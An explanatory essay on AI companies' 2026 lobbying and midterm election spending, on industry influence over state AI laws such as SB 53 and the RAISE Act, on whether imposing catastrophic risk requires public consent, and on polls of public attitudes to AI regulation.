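AI companies have spent more on lobbying as new rules have become more likely. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying, nearly three times as much as before, and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Infobae reported that Anthropic spent another $2.11 million in the third quarter and OpenAI another $1.53 million. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter, the most of any large technology company.

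These sums are small compared with the companies' election spending. Two rival networks of political groups, both with money from the AI industry, fought over how strictly to regulate it. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reported their totals in the week of the November vote, when a few races were still undecided.

| Network | Aim | Backers include | Spending | Candidates elected to Congress |
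|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light federal regulation | Marc Andreessen, Greg Brockman | At least $54 million | 41 of 48 |
| Public First | Stricter regulation | Dario Amodei | More than $63 million | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's success rate is misleading because it backed many candidates in safe seats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. In South Carolina, Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million supporting a Republican senator who lost a seat her party usually holds easily. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) calculates that the side backed by AI and cryptocurrency groups lost nine of the first 12 competitive races called.

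The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote the state's original RAISE Act. Public First spent $15 million to support him, but he lost. Other politicians may have taken the race as a warning against regulating AI, but it also mobilised people who wanted regulation. Brockman backed out of giving Leading the Future a second $25 million after OpenAI's staff objected. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, won a seat in Congress with Public First's help.

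Musk spent over $445 million, far more than either network, though not mainly on AI policy. The Straits Times' *US midterms* reported that $205 million of it went to Texas, where the Republican he supported for the Senate lost. So spending did not win the most contested races in 2026, but it can still buy access to lawmakers, and a group needs far fewer allies to block a bill than to pass one.

### When companies shape their own rules

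Companies know more about frontier AI than legislators do, so some influence over the rules is unavoidable and even useful. It becomes a problem when the final law requires little more than they were already doing. SB 53 is a fair example. The bill's findings state that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted and published safety frameworks. Anthropic supported the bill, while two industry groups opposed it and three others wanted changes, according to the California State Assembly. A law that makes Anthropic's existing practice a legal duty adds little burden for Anthropic and forces less careful competitors to catch up. The public benefits from that too, so a company's support for a law does not prove that the law is weak.

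Revisions weakened both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. An earlier version of SB 53 required outside audits from 2030, but the final law requires none. New York's amendment cut the maximum fines by nine tenths, leaving them at $1 million for a company's first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The public record doesn't show how much of this was due to lobbying and how much to legislators' own doubts or their wish for similar rules in both states.

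Lawsuits and federal pressure can also weaken or block state AI laws. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one while lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department were pending, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported that the White House used that word for a Utah Republican's frontier AI bill, which died in the state Senate after passing a House committee without dissent. The bill's sponsor then beat a sitting state senator in a primary and plans to bring it back.

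Both sides of the election fight also depended on people who profit from AI. Amodei wants stricter rules than Brockman does, but neither was funding candidates who would shut down his company. A debate between the two networks leaves out people who think no one should build frontier AI yet.

### Does imposing a grave risk require consent?

Most people would think a man needs his neighbours' permission to keep explosives in his house that have a 10% chance of destroying the street, however useful the explosives might be. Coxon made a version of this argument when he resigned, and some builders think frontier AI is at least as risky as the explosives. The people it could kill include billions who are not customers or shareholders and cannot move out of the way, so the builders should get their agreement first.

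Requiring unanimous agreement to a risk is unworkable, because one objector could stop everyone from driving. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a weaker test, that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving roughly passes, since most people use the roads and the law limits how dangerously anyone may drive. Frontier AI might pass if its benefits reached nearly everyone and a public authority set the limits on risk. It is harder to defend when a few founders receive billions of dollars and set most of those limits themselves.

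Defenders of the companies can answer that the public has already agreed in the usual way. The companies operate lawfully, and elected governments could ban or license frontier AI but have chosen not to. Millions of people choose to use the products, and anyone the products injure can sue. Defenders can also argue that requiring permission only from developers who admit a danger would reward those who deny it, and that delay would put people at risk without their consent, such as patients whom an earlier cure might have saved.

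Customers can accept a risk for themselves but not for people who have never used the product. A court cannot help anyone after a global catastrophe. Congress's failure to act is weak evidence that voters consent, because 41 senators can block a bill that most voters want. Even if Congress did pass a law, it could not consent on behalf of the people at risk in other countries.

The point about delay is stronger, because any decision about AI, including a decision to wait, exposes some people to risks they never accepted. The consent argument therefore supports giving the decision to a body that answers to the public, but it does not show that this body should say no. Whether ordinary law provides enough consent also depends on the size of the danger. It probably would if the chance of catastrophe were one in a billion, but few people would say so if the chance were one in ten.

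### What the public wants

In the NBC exit poll for the November 2026 elections, two thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, NDTV Profit reported. 56% called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their vote, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Neither result shows what voters want the government to do.

The 2024 survey by McClain and colleagues asked whether people worried more that the US government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Among the public, 58% chose "not far enough", as did 56% of the experts. But 62% of the public had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, so many people seem to want more regulation from a government they don't trust to do it well. Confidence in American companies was also low, with 59% of the public having little or none in them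 to develop and use AI responsibly.

None of these questions was about who should decide whether a company may build a more powerful model. A useful poll would offer several answers, such as the company, its shareholders, an independent regulator, Congress or an international body, and include separate questions about training and releasing a model.

Voters have had a direct say over one part of the AI business, its data centres. NDTV Profit reported that 43 cities voted to restrict data centres, which cities can do because local governments control land use. A company that loses such a vote can still build in another city.
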